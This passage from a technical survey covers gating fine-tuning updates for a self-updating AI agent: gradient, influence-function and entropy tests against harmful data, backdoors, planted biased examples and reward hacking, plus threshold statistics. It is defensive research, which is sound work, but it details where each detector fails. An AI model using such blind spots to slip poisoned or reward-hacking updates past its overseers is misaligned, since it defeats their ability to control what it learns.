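With SafeGrad, an average of 4.0% of answers were unsafe when 5% to 25% of the training data was harmful, compared with 49.4% for undefended training. Accuracy on the customer's task was only 0.6 points lower. Projection accounts for only part of the improvement, because SafeGrad also trains on the safety examples at every step. When 20% of the data was harmful, just mixing safety examples into the training left 32.7% of answers unsafe. SafeGrad left 11.7% unsafe with an ordinary loss on those examples, and 4.4% with the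 KL divergence from the original model as the trusted loss.

*NeuronGuard* (2026) randomly picks which of the two conflicting gradients to correct, so that the correction doesn't always favor the same goal. There is less reason to treat the two gradients equally in a gate, because only one of them comes from a trusted source.

### When the trusted gradient is almost zero

The first-order rule is weakest on behaviour the model has already learned well, which is most of what a reference set contains. Training lowers a loss until its gradient is small, so $g_T^\top d$ is close to zero for almost any update, and the second-order term determines how much damage the update does. When the model's answers match those in the reference set, $H$ is approximately the Fisher matrix, so the gate again measures distance.

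Suppose deleting immediately is right for one request in ten, and the folder agent already does so at that rate. The gradient of the trusted loss with respect to the log-odds of deletion is the agent's rate minus the right rate, which is zero. The first-order rule therefore predicts no harm from any update, including the one that raises the deletion rate to 0.3 and increases the trusted loss by 0.116 nats.

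In practice, the gate estimates the right deletion rate from examples, so its verdict on a dangerous habit would depend on which 20 requests someone had collected. If three of the 20 reference answers are deletions, the gradient is −0.05 and the test favours more deletion. If only one is, the gradient is +0.05 and the test opposes more deletion. Random samples of 20 would contain three deletions 19% of the time and one deletion 27% of the time.

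Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, measured the same weakness in small image classifiers that learned one task and then another. When a network had learned the old task well, that task's gradient was only 2% to 7% as long as the new task's. Where forgetting was slow, the first-order estimate of the damage was nearly useless for ranking how much networks forgot. Its rank correlations on three datasets were between −0.29 and 0.04, compared with 0.71 to 0.87 for the second-order estimate. In a network that had only half learned the old task, the first-order estimate ranked forgetting better (0.43 against 0.17).

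The second-order damage can be large. *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) found that updates for a new task tend towards the directions in which the old task's loss curves most steeply, and that they caused roughly a thousand times more forgetting than random changes. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) applies the same expansion to models after long pretraining, and *Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars* (2026) applies it to models after safety training. Gradient conflict therefore can't explain all the safety a model loses through fine-tuning.

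One remedy is Kwapong's *Lie bracket* test, which combines direction with curvature. It consists mainly of the old task's second-derivative matrix multiplied by the new task's gradient, which measures how fast the old task's gradient would grow as the new task trains. Kwapong computed it from a small summary stored at the end of the old task. For slow forgetting, the Lie bracket's rank correlation with the eventual damage was 0.70 to 0.81, compared with 0.33 to 0.58 for the Fisher penalty of elastic weight consolidation. For fast forgetting, the Fisher penalty did better on two datasets and about equally well on the third. The networks tested had fewer than 300,000 weights, so the comparison may not hold for language models.

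SafeGrad's KL loss is an extreme case of the near-zero gradient. At the original model, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is exactly zero and the first training step has nothing to project against. After the weights have moved by $D$, the gradient is about $FD$, and its inner product with the next update $d$ is about $D^\top F d$. This is positive if the update takes the model further from the original and negative if it brings the model back. A gate could use this inner product to watch for drift, but it is still a measure of distance from the original model.

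### GradShield: scoring examples by their effect on refusals

The other way out is to choose a trusted measure that isn't at its minimum. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, give the model one harmful prompt and compare its logits for two possible first words, "I" (as in "I cannot") and "Sure":

$$S = \text{logit}(\text{I}) - \text{logit}(\text{Sure}).$$

Each training example $x$ then gets the score $u(x)^\top \nabla S$, where $u(x)$ is the example's gradient after the training software rescales it. Training moves the weights against $u(x)$, so a positive score means the example would lower $S$ and weaken the refusal. This is the first-order rule with $-S$ as the trusted loss.

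A difference between logits keeps its gradient even when the model refuses almost every time. If the folder agent deletes immediately with probability 0.001, the loss on "ask for confirmation" has a gradient of only 0.001 with respect to the log-odds of deletion. The log-odds are a difference between two logits, and their gradient with respect to themselves is 1 however rare deletion is.

The provider first trains on all the customer's data and tests the resulting model for safety. If the model passes, the provider filters nothing. If it fails, GradShield scores every example using the original model and fits bell curves to the scores. If two curves fit much better than one, it sets the threshold between them. Otherwise it sets the threshold two standard deviations above the mean. The provider removes the examples above the threshold, retrains the original model on the rest, and tests both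 safety and usefulness. The threshold is then lowered if the new model is unsafe, or raised if it is safe but not useful enough. If no threshold works within a set number of rounds, the provider rejects the request.

In the main experiments, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples. The table gives the percentage of harmful questions that the model answered without a refusal phrase:

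| Harmful data | No defence | Llama Guard filter | Safety examples mixed in | GradShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit harmful instructions | 98 | 7 | 93 | 1 |
| Red-teaming conversations | 16 | 11 | 0 | 6 |
| Identity shift | 75 | 53 | 8 | 1 |

Llama Guard, a model that judges whether each example's content is harmful, nearly matched GradShield on explicit instructions. It did badly on the identity-shift data, which teach the model being trained to act as an obedient character but contain nothing overtly harmful. A gradient test is most useful on data like these, because the harm comes from how the examples change the model. With GradShield, the model's summaries were as good as those from undefended training. On four other tasks, GradShield held unsafe answers to between 0% and 5%. Accuracy on those tasks ranged from 2 to 3 points lower than without a defence to 4 points higher, which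 is within the noise for test sets of 100 questions.

GradShield uses a single probe prompt, whose scores had a correlation of 0.92 with the average over nine others. It still worked when every harmful answer began "I can help with this", leaving 7% unsafe answers. It was less effective when most of the dataset was harmful. With 50% harmful examples, one round of filtering left 26% unsafe answers and a second round left 1%, but with 90%, two rounds still left 25%. The curve-fitting has to find the harmful group before it can remove it, which gets harder when most examples are harmful.

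### Antibody: turning examples down during training

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, keep every example but reduce the weight of suspicious ones in each training batch. Their score doesn't use gradient direction. It compares the probability that the model gives to the supplied answer $y$ with the probability it gives to a stock refusal $y_r$:

$$r_i = \ln \frac{\pi(y_i|x_i)}{\pi(y_r|x_i)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}.$$

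The constant $\tau$ controls how much the weights differ. With $\tau = 1$, two examples scoring 2 and −1 get weights of 0.95 and 0.05. A safe model is more likely to refuse a harmful prompt than to give the harmful answer, so a harmful example gets a low weight and contributes little to the update.

The weights depend on the model staying safe while it trains, so the model is prepared in advance with harmful examples that the developer supplies. One part of the preparation flattens the loss on harmful examples so that their gradients start out small. Another part trains the model to keep refusing after a simulated harmful step.

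In the standard test, Llama-2-7B trained on 1,000 examples, of which 80% were school maths problems and 20% were harmful. Without a defence, 23.9% of its answers were unsafe. The flat-loss preparation cut this to 13.0%, adding the weights cut it to 4.4%, and adding the refusal training cut it to 1.2%. Accuracy on the maths problems was poor in both cases, at 15.1% with the defence and 10.9% without it. With the defence, Qwen-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B gave unsafe answers less than 1% of the time, and varying the harmful share between 5% and 25% made almost no difference.

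Open-ended instructions were much harder. In a single run on AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, Nguyen and colleagues measured 24.2% unsafe answers with Antibody and 11.4% with Lisa, an older method that alternates between customer data and safety data. The difference may be because general requests resemble harmful ones more than maths problems do, which would make a refusal a less reliable measure.

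The formula has two drawbacks when used as a gate. The weights in a batch always add up to 1, so it can't reject a whole batch, and if every example is harmful, the model still trains on them at full strength. It also gives a low weight to any example that corrects a needless refusal, because the model is still more likely to refuse. If the agent wrongly turns down requests from security researchers, Antibody will slow the training that would fix this.

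### GradSentry: how widely a gradient spreads

GradShield and Antibody both depend on the model's tendency to refuse. Neither is designed for a *backdoor*, where planted examples teach the model to misbehave only when a trigger appears, such as a rare word. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looks for backdoors without using a trusted gradient. It measures how widely each example's gradient spreads over different directions.

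The gradient for one layer of a network is a matrix, which can be broken down into a sum of simple patterns. The strength of each pattern is a *singular value*. For every example, GradSentry computes the gradient of the output layer (the one that turns the model's internal state into scores for each token), keeps an eighth of its rows and columns, and finds the 16 largest singular values. It divides each by their sum, giving proportions $p_1, \dots, p_{16}$, and calculates

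$$\bar{H} = -\frac{1}{\ln 16} \sum_{j=1}^{16} p_j \ln p_j.$$

This normalised entropy is 0 if one pattern has all the strength and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. With only two singular values, strengths of 9 and 1 would give 0.47, while 5 and 5 would give 1. Zhao and colleagues expect poisoned examples to score higher because the model has to learn both the normal task and the response to the trigger from them.

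GradSentry draws a smooth curve through the distribution of scores and sets the threshold at the lowest point between the peaks nearest 0 and 1. If there aren't two clear peaks, it uses 0.7. It removes every example that scores above the threshold before training starts.

Zhao and colleagues tested GradSentry on Llama-2-7B with four question-answering datasets and four kinds of trigger, poisoning 10% of each dataset. Without a defence, the backdoors worked between 50% and 99.5% of the time. GradSentry caught every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger, and no backdoor worked afterwards. On three datasets, at most about 5% of the examples it removed were clean, but on the fourth, WebQA, 42% to 46% were. It also caught every poisoned example when the poisoned share of the data ranged from 1% to 90%. The few tests against attackers who knew the method gave similar results.

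Entropy may partly measure the length of the answer. Each token in an answer adds at most one pattern to the output layer's gradient. If the loss covers only the answer, a two-token answer can't score above 0.25, while adding ten tokens raises that limit to about 0.9. All four attacks took answers that are often just a name or a date and appended the same long string telling the user to click a link. The results therefore can't show whether entropy detects poisoning or only longer answers. If it mostly detects length, it could flag the long answers that a coding agent normally produces and miss a backdoor that changes one word.

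### From a dataset to one live update

A filter that works before training can compare thousands of examples and look for a gap between two groups. GradShield can also go back to the original model and try another threshold. A gate in a five-hour loop has less information and may receive only the finished update, which sums the effects of all the examples. If 95 examples each lower the trusted loss by one unit and five each raise it by ten, the loss falls by 45 overall and the update passes. Scoring each example separately would identify the five that raise it, so the gate needs the batch before training as well as the weight change afterwards.

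GradSentry can't work from a finished LoRA adapter either. When Zhao and colleagues computed the entropy from adapter gradients, even the best threshold separated the groups poorly. Thresholds also don't transfer well between models. The best value is around 0.70 for Qwen2.5-7B and around 0.80 for Vicuna, so if a live batch is too small to show two peaks, the gate would need a threshold from earlier batches of the same model.

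The gate's designer also has to choose which model to compute gradients on. Hu and colleagues scored one mixed dataset using a series of models that had already trained on some harmful data. As those models became less safe, GradShield stopped separating harmful examples from harmless ones, and the models trained on its selections became harmful too. If a live agent has already trained on poisoned data, its own gradients are unreliable for judging the next batch, which is a reason to use the anchor model. But the anchor's gradients become outdated as the live weights move away from it. In Kwapong's fast-forgetting tests on handwritten digits, the Lie bracket had a rank correlation of 0.69 with forgetting when computed from old data at the current weights, and 0.40 when computed from the stored summary. A gate could score each batch on both models and hold the update if the scores disagree.

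All three methods were tested on supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate every example. In reinforcement learning, which Composer's loop uses, a bad reward reverses an action's gradient, so training on a harmful action can teach the model to avoid the harm. GradShield's score can account for this if the gate also reverses the score's sign. But GradSentry gives the same score to an example that trains a backdoor into the model and one that trains it out, because reversing a gradient doesn't change its singular values.

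## Estimating what each training example would do: influence functions

Gradient alignment predicts what one small training step on an example does to the trusted loss. An *influence function* instead predicts how the trusted loss would differ if the example had more weight in the training data and training ran to completion. The idea comes from robust statistics in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to neural networks in 2017.

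### The formula

Suppose a model has finished training, so the gradient of its average training loss is zero. Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$. Its gradient $g_z$ pushes the weights away from the old minimum, and they settle where the rest of the data pushes back equally hard. Let $C$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss (its *curvature*). The push-back against a movement $d$ is $Cd$, so

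$$C d + \varepsilon\, g_z \approx 0, \qquad d \approx -\varepsilon\, C^{-1} g_z.$$

Multiplying by the trusted gradient $g_T$ gives the change in the trusted loss per unit of extra weight:

$$I(z) = -\, g_T^\top\, C^{-1} g_z.$$

The example's gradient $g_z$ determines the direction and strength of its push on the weights, the inverse curvature $C^{-1}$ determines how far the weights move in each direction in response, and $g_T$ converts that movement into a change in the trusted loss. A positive score means that the example increases the trusted loss. Deleting one of the $n$ training examples corresponds to $\varepsilon = -1/n$, so the formula estimates the result of retraining without it.

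If $C$ is the identity matrix, the weights move equally easily in every direction and the score becomes $-g_T^\top g_z$. This is the alignment rule from the previous section with a step size of 1.

Curvature can reverse a ranking. Take a model with two weights, a trusted gradient of $(1, 1)$ and two training examples, A with gradient $(-4, 0)$ and B with gradient $(0, -1)$. Plain alignment gives A a score of 4 and B a score of 1, so A looks four times as harmful. But suppose the curvature matrix is

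$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The scores are now 0.4 for A and 2 for B. The rest of the data constrains the first weight tightly and the second loosely, so A's strong push moves the first weight only a little, while B's weak push moves the second a long way.

Both rankings are right, but at different times. With a step size of 0.05, one step on A raises the trusted loss by 0.2 and one step on B raises it by 0.05. Each later step on the ordinary data then halves the damage from A (a factor of $1 - 0.05 \times 10$) but removes only 2.5% of the damage from B. After three such steps, B's damage is larger than A's, and after ten, A's is almost gone while B's is still 0.039. A is therefore the greater concern if the gate is meant to limit damage over the next five hours, and B if it is meant to limit damage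 next month.

### What a live agent does to the assumptions

The derivation of influence functions assumes the model is at the minimum of its training loss. A loop like Composer's trains on a few hours of data and moves on to the next batch, so it never reaches the minimum that adding an example is supposed to shift.

**A well-behaved loss.** The loss must also curve upwards in every direction around a single lowest point. A large network's loss is flat in many directions, which makes $C$ impossible to invert, and curves downwards in others. The usual fix, described in *Steering by Influence* (2026), is to replace $C$ with the Gauss–Newton matrix, a version of the curvature that is never negative, and add a constant $\lambda$ to its diagonal. For a language model's standard loss, the Gauss–Newton matrix is the Fisher matrix computed on the training prompts.

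The constant $\lambda$, called *damping*, affects which examples look dangerous, even if an engineer chooses it only to make the calculation stable. In the two-weight example, A ranks first again for any $\lambda$ above about 2.7, and a very large $\lambda$ gives the same ranking as plain alignment.

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) compares influence scores for neural networks with the results of retraining without an example, and finds that they often match poorly. The scores are much better at approximating how the model would change if it fitted one example better or worse while a penalty kept its weights and outputs close to their present values. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts this interpretation for language models. The interpretation suits a gate fairly well, since a gate also starts from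 the present model, but it means that the scores no longer predict the results of retraining.

Influence functions use a straight-line approximation that works best for small changes, such as the effect of one example among a million. It is least reliable when many similar examples push the weights in the same direction, which can happen in a live batch if one user supplies dozens of them.

Adding the scores of several examples ignores any interaction between the examples. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *A Snapshot of Influence* that removing every record with a harmful score was often worse than removing only some of them, probably for this reason.

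The formula also ignores the order of training. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, trained a tiny network to learn the features of animals and plants. The example "dog" helped the network with "sparrow" while it was learning to tell animals from plants, but hurt later, when it was learning to tell mammals from birds. Retraining without "dog" confirmed that the influence changed sign. Lee and colleagues also saw influence between tokens change abruptly during the training of language models, so a score computed at an earlier checkpoint may no longer be right, even in sign.

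### A defence for data streams from 2021

The closest early precedent for a gate based on this formula is *Influence Based Defense Against Data Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning* (Seetharaman, Malaviya and colleagues, 2021), which computes each arriving point's impact with the influence formula and alters suspicious points. *Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings* (Collinge, Lupu and Munoz Gonzalez, 2019) had already proposed judging each arriving point by its impact, but its defence rejects points whose impact is too large instead of altering them.

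The learner is a logistic regression, a simple classifier with two possible answers, which updates its weights after every example. Its loss is bowl-shaped, so it satisfies one of the assumptions that language models break. Each new point must first pass an older filter, the *slab defence*, which discards points that lie too far from their own class along the line between the two class averages. If a point passes, the influence defence calculates the length of $C^{-1} g_z$, which is how far the point would move the weights. If that length is at least the average for a window of recent points, the defence adjusts the point's features to lower its influence, and the learner trains on the adjusted version.

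The defence doesn't use a trusted gradient, so despite its name it is a distance test and can't distinguish a correction from poison. Because its threshold is an average of recent scores, some points will exceed it even in a clean stream.

Seetharaman and colleagues tested two attacks on six small datasets, with a poisoning budget of 10% of the training data. The table gives the classifier's accuracy, in per cent, under the attack that chooses each poisoned point to do the most damage to the current model. "Optimal" is the name of a learning-rate schedule in the software library they used.

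| Dataset | Slab only, fixed rate 0.01 | Slab only, "optimal" | Slab and influence, "optimal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian credit | 87 | 57 | 62 |
| Banknotes | 87 | 95 | 98 |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 99 | 58 | 92 |
| Spam | 85 | 72 | 69 |
| Breast cancer | 88 | 49 | 71 |
| Bags and sandals | 92 | 98 | 98 |

Accuracy on handwritten digits rose from 58% to 92%, but a different learning rate would have avoided the damage that this gain repaired. On four of the six datasets, the slab defence with small fixed steps did better than the two defences together did with the "optimal" schedule. At the fixed rates, adding the influence step made little difference on average, and in the worst case (banknotes under the other attack) it cut accuracy from 76% to 58%. Even with no attack, the slab filter lowered training accuracy on synthetic data from 76% to 68%, and the influence step lowered it to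 66%.

### From classifiers to learning agents

Later work on reinforcement learning is closer to the setting of a self-updating agent. Hu, Wu and colleagues score every record in the latest round of experience by gradient alignment, without curvature, and drop some of the worst before computing the update. On simple games and control tasks, their agents needed 20% to 67% fewer rounds to match ordinary training. When they trained a 2.7-billion-parameter language model to be less toxic, the filter dropped about half the data in each round and cut total running time to roughly a quarter.

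Their trusted measure is the agent's own estimated reward on the same round of data. This removes the need to collect a reference set, but the filter can't detect a faulty reward. In a loop with a reward hack like Composer's, the examples that teach the hack would score as helpful. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) avoids this by scoring each attempt against a separate validation set of human-preferred answers, which is closer to a gate's reference set. It keeps only the attempts with a positive estimated influence.

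A second weakness is that the estimate covers only one round, while an example also affects every later round. It changes the weights from which later updates start and, by changing the agent's behaviour, the data that the agent collects. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) follows an example's effect through both channels, with the same step-by-step shrinking as in the two-weight example. In a simulated moon landing, some records looked harmful within one round but helped over several.

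They then checked the scores against real retraining on two simulated robots, over two rounds. Scores computed without curvature had rank correlations of 0.06 and 0.14 with the true effects. Following each example's effect through later steps raised the correlations to 0.19 and 0.22, and including the change in future data added almost nothing. A correlation of about 0.2 would still put many individual examples on the wrong side of a threshold.

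Liu and colleagues turned the scores into a filter. It trains normally for up to five rounds, scores all the records in hindsight from the end of that run, discards the worst, then goes back to the start and trains again on the rest. The filter reduced the experience needed to reach a given performance by more than 40% on average. A trial run is harmless in a simulator, but in a loop like Composer's the experience comes from users, so a five-round trial would mean serving them unfiltered versions for about a day before deciding what to filter.

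### IF-Guide: training against the worst tokens

Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, use influence to change how a model is trained. They first tested the standard method on a 160-million-parameter model. They removed the training documents with the most influence on toxic text and retrained the model from scratch. Removing up to 10% of the documents lowered toxicity by at most a tenth. Removing half lowered it by a third, but also made the model markedly worse at predicting ordinary text.

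One cause was that ordinary words and punctuation have a large influence on all text, toxic or not. IF-Guide therefore replaces the target gradient with a difference between two:

$$S = (\bar g_{\text{toxic}} - \bar g_{\text{safe}})^\top\, C^{-1} g_{\text{token}}.$$

Here $\bar g_{\text{toxic}}$ and $\bar g_{\text{safe}}$ are average gradients of the log-probability of toxic and harmless text. A log-probability has the opposite sign to a loss, so a high $S$ marks a token that promotes toxic text. As in GradShield's comparison of "I" with "Sure", influences common to both sides cancel. IF-Guide also scores single tokens, since a long document may contain only one toxic sentence.

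It then selects the high-scoring tokens and their immediate neighbours, up to 2% of all tokens, and reverses the sign of their terms in the loss. This trains the model not to predict the selected tokens, while it learns to predict the rest as usual. For a model with a billion parameters, the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 59% to 6.5%. Filtering out documents that a toxicity classifier had flagged lowered it only to 36%, even though the same classifier judged the results.

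Training with IF-Guide made the model less fluent. Its perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose from 18.7 to 22.2. Applying IF-Guide to models that had already finished their main training cut toxicity nearly as much and raised perplexity by at most 0.5%. Coalson and colleagues suggest running it on each new portion of data as it arrives. A small stand-in model can score the data, which takes 7.5 hours on one processor per billion tokens.

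In a live agent, a scoring mistake would do more harm under IF-Guide than under a filter. If a correct answer is wrongly flagged, IF-Guide trains the model to avoid it, while a filter only discards that example.

### Whether the highest scores belong to the right examples

Training involves chance, so an example can score high in one run and low in the next just because the data was shuffled differently. *F-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats influence as a hypothesis test in which an observer tries to tell, despite this randomness, whether the example was in the training data.

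Their method, f-INE, records gradient alignment with the target behaviour at many points during training, for random batches with the example and for random batches without it. This gives two spreads of values. An observer who sets a threshold between them will have a false-alarm rate $\alpha$ and a miss rate $\beta$, and the influence is

$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) - \Phi^{-1}(\beta),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If the observer can do no better than guess, with $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.95$, then $\mu = 0$. If the miss rate is only 0.2 at the same false-alarm rate, $\mu$ is about 2.5. The method tries every threshold and keeps the largest value.

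Panda and colleagues added 50 instructions with subtly negative answers about Joe Biden to LIMA, a set of about 1,000 clean examples, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the mixture. f-INE ranked more than 60% of the planted instructions in its top 20%, compared with 44% for LESS, a method that averages gradient alignment over training. One planted example was a wistful story about Biden's childhood. LESS scored it 0.04 because its average alignment was unremarkable, but the alignment was very high at a few points, and f-INE scored it 2.64.

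A gate that deleted the top 20% would remove about 210 examples, of which a little over 30 are poisoned. It would lose nearly 180 clean examples and leave up to 20 poisoned ones in place. The method also needs 100 checkpoints from a training run, plus a second model to cancel out shared trends, so the model has already learned from the poison before the scores can be computed.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested what a high influence score detects, using GPT-2-type models trained from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They trained one model with sentences that had a certain property, such as a reflexive pronoun ("The boy hurt himself"), and another after removing every such sentence they could find. For test questions that only the first model got right, they checked whether the ten most influential training sentences had the property.

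They compared three versions of the formula. GradSim leaves out curvature, TrackStar estimates it from compressed gradients, and K-FAC uses the Kronecker approximation described earlier for the Fisher matrix. On average, all three favoured sentences with the right property, but success rates varied widely. At best, 86% of the top ten sentences had the property for phrases like "there are few cars", 51% for two other grammatical patterns, and 30% for reflexives, where a plain keyword search scored 100%. K-FAC did best on grammar, TrackStar on facts, and GradSim came last on both.

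Many of the misses were near misses. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive but plausibly helps a model learn that "boy" goes with "himself". For facts such as the capital of France, only 19% of K-FAC's top ten examples mentioned both the country and the city, while 66% mentioned just one. The models may learn from such sentences, in which case the scores are correct even though a person reading the list would not recognise the cause. The models were small and Sindlinger and colleagues used one random seed, so their percentages are a rough guide at most. But a gate that deleted data by influence could easily remove harmless examples that resemble the harmful ones.

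### Live decisions and later diagnosis

During a live update, the gate is mostly used to predict the effect of the next step, and plain gradient alignment is the correct first-order estimate of that effect. Curvature matters more for effects that last through many later updates, but inverting the curvature matrix takes a lot of computation. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, left curvature out because they only wanted to rank examples. They scored all 939,343 examples of a public fine-tuning dataset by their gradient alignment with unsafe answers, removed the top 20% and trained three small models on the rest. A standard jailbreak attack then succeeded 37% of the time on the Qwen model, compared with 48% after training on the full dataset and 47% when another language model had chosen which examples to remove. The models kept most of their other abilities.

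A live gate could use influence scores to drop the worst examples from a batch and recompute the update. The new update should still go through the distance and behaviour tests. A few bad scores would be weaker grounds for rejecting a whole update or blaming a particular user.

Influence is better suited to diagnosis after something has gone wrong. The operator then has examples of the bad behaviour, which give a much more specific target gradient than a general reference set, and has time to include curvature and average over several runs. Reddy and colleagues tried this on two models that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code. They compared the insecure examples with closely matched secure ones, using each model's own harmful answers as the target. A random insecure example outscored a random secure one 87% of the time in the Mistral model but only 60% in the Qwen model,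 compared with 50% by chance.

At that accuracy, influence scores can identify examples to investigate but cannot show that those examples caused the behaviour. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) uses them this way for models that summarise text. It first trains on the possibly poisoned data, then passes the 20% of examples with the largest influence, in either direction, to a second filter that examines their meaning. The direct check is to go back to the last good checkpoint, retrain without the suspected examples and see whether the behaviour returns. To do this, an operator must have kept the batches, their order and the old checkpoints.

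Diagnosis can also find faults that nobody introduced on purpose. Hu, Wu and colleagues examined the most harmful records in a small grid game and found that many had a reward estimate with the wrong sign, so the agent got credit for a bad move or a penalty for a good one.

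## Setting the threshold when the test is repeated thousands of times

Every test described so far produces a score. The gate needs a *cut-off*, the score beyond which it stops an update.

### From a score to a cut-off

Engineers can find a score's normal range by computing it on clean updates, such as those trained on data that people have checked. If they set the cut-off at the tenth-highest score from 200 clean updates, about 5% of later clean updates will exceed it by chance and be wrongly rejected. With only 200 updates, the actual false-rejection rate could easily be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Setting a cut-off that rejects only one clean update in 1,000 would take at least 1,000 clean updates.

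To estimate the false-acceptance rate, engineers need labelled harmful updates. A live agent rarely supplies these, so engineers have to make some by deliberately poisoning data or breaking the reward. If the gate stops 18 out of 20, the estimated detection rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 70% to 97%. This estimate covers only the kinds of harm the engineers thought of.

Clean scores can shift as the agent learns, so engineers have to keep measuring both rates. Trying several cut-offs and keeping the one that performs best, as in STABLE's main results, is not calibration, because some of that cut-off's apparent advantage will be luck.

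### Ten harmful updates in ten thousand

Suppose 10 of the next 10,000 updates are harmful. The gate detects 90% of harmful updates and raises false alarms on 5% of clean ones. It catches 9 harmful updates, misses 1 and wrongly stops about 500 clean ones. A reviewer would go through about 57 stopped updates to find each harmful one. At Composer's top speed, 10,000 updates take nearly six years, so the workload is under two reviews a week. If the gate rejects updates instead of holding them for review, the agent loses one useful update in twenty.

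If the scores of clean and harmful updates follow bell curves of equal width, raising the cut-off to cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1% leaves only about 10 false alarms. But detection falls to 43%, so the gate misses about 6 of the 10 harmful updates. Reducing both false alarms and missed updates requires a test that separates the two groups better.

### When updating does more good than harm

Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning*, give a condition for when gated updates help on average. Let $\pi$ be the share of proposed updates that are beneficial, $G$ their average gain and $L$ the average loss from a harmful one. The gate accepts a share $a$ of the beneficial updates and $b$ of the harmful ones. The expected change is positive exactly when

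$$\pi a G > (1-\pi)\, b L.$$

With $\pi = 0.9$, $a = 0.8$, $G = 1$ and $L = 20$, the two sides are 0.72 and 0.10 at $b = 0.05$, so the agent gains by updating. At $b = 0.4$, they are 0.72 and 0.80, so the agent would do better never to update. The two sides are equal at $b = 0.36$.

The condition compares a gated agent with a frozen one. Without a gate, $a$ and $b$ are both 1, and the average update in this example loses 1.1. The gate with $b = 0.4$ loses only 0.08 per update, so it is still far better than no gate.

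The same arithmetic shows when the gate that stops 500 clean updates is the best choice, assuming that every clean update is useful and every stopped update is lost. If the harm from one harmful update is less than the benefit of about 55 useful ones, accepting everything is best. If it is more than the benefit of about 9,500, freezing the model is best. The gate is best only between these two values. That range is wide, but $L$ is very hard to estimate for an agent that could delete a company's files.

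### Extra tests with the same blind spots

Suppose a gate accepts an update only if it passes two tests, each of which misses 20% of harmful updates. If their errors are independent, only 4% of harmful updates pass both, but if both tests miss the same updates, the rate stays at 20%. A KL test and a Fisher test on the same reference set are likely to miss many of the same updates, because both measure the same change on the same prompts. Each added test can also block additional useful updates.

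Cheng and colleagues saw complete overlap in an experiment on a coding agent. The agent's weights stayed frozen, and its "updates" were short written instructions for repairing programs. The gate used public examples, private tests the agent never saw, and checks that a program's outputs related to each other as they should. Over 27 runs of 12 rounds each, the private tests alone would have led to the same decision as the full gate all 324 times.

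The full gate accepted 63 instructions, and none lowered the agent's score on hidden tasks. A looser gate, which only compared average scores on the public tests, accepted 287, of which 11 did harm. Yet the agent with the looser gate finished with a higher score, 0.953 against 0.862, because the full gate had blocked improvements that outweighed the harm it prevented.

In those runs, the agent used each instruction only on the kind of task the gate had tested it on. When the agent applied them to every task, 6 of the 12 instructions that the strict gate had accepted did harm. A weight update can also affect every task, including those the tests don't cover, so a measured false-acceptance rate may be far too low.

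### Asking the same questions again

Many self-improving systems simply keep any change that raises the score on a fixed set of test questions. Ignoring ties, a useless change passes about half the time. A significance test at the 5% level is much stricter, but out of 100 useless changes it still accepts five on average, and the chance that it accepts at least one is over 99%.

Reusing the same questions makes the problem worse. If an update passes because it happens to suit the 40 questions in the test, the next update starts from those weights and inherits the lucky fit. Each decision leaks a little information about the questions into the model, even if nobody trains on them, and the scores gradually stop measuring performance on anything else.

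*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) covers this problem for medical software. In its setup, the developer learns only whether each modification was approved. Each answer can still affect what the developer submits next, so there is one possible first test, two possible second tests, four possible third tests and so on, for a total of 1,023 over ten rounds. The standard *Bonferroni correction* divides the allowed error rate among all of them, so a 5% limit becomes about 0.005% per test. A loop that takes five hours per round would complete ten rounds in about two days.

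Feng and colleagues make the correction less severe in two ways. When the gate approves a modification, they pass that test's error allowance to later tests. They also account for correlated errors, which arise because successive modifications are usually similar. In their experiments, these procedures approved substantially more good modifications while still controlling the error. The test data must be independent examples from the population the software will serve.

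### PACE: betting on each change

A sequential test checks the evidence as it arrives and stops as soon as there is enough to decide. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) applies a betting-based sequential test to agents that rewrite their own prompts. The old and new versions answer the same questions, and the test counts only those that exactly one version gets right. If the change is useless, either version is equally likely to be the one that is right.

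The gate starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets half of its current stake on the new version each time. A win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. The gate accepts the change once the stake reaches 20, which takes eight wins in a row, or ten wins and one loss. If the questions run out first, it rejects the change.

Statisticians call such a running stake an *e-process*. For a useless change the bets are fair, so the average stake stays at 1. If more than 5% of useless changes reached a stake of 20 and stopped there, the average would rise above 1. So at most 5% of useless changes can reach 20 and pass, no matter when the gate stops. An ordinary 5% test doesn't keep its error rate at 5% if someone checks after every question and stops at the first good result.

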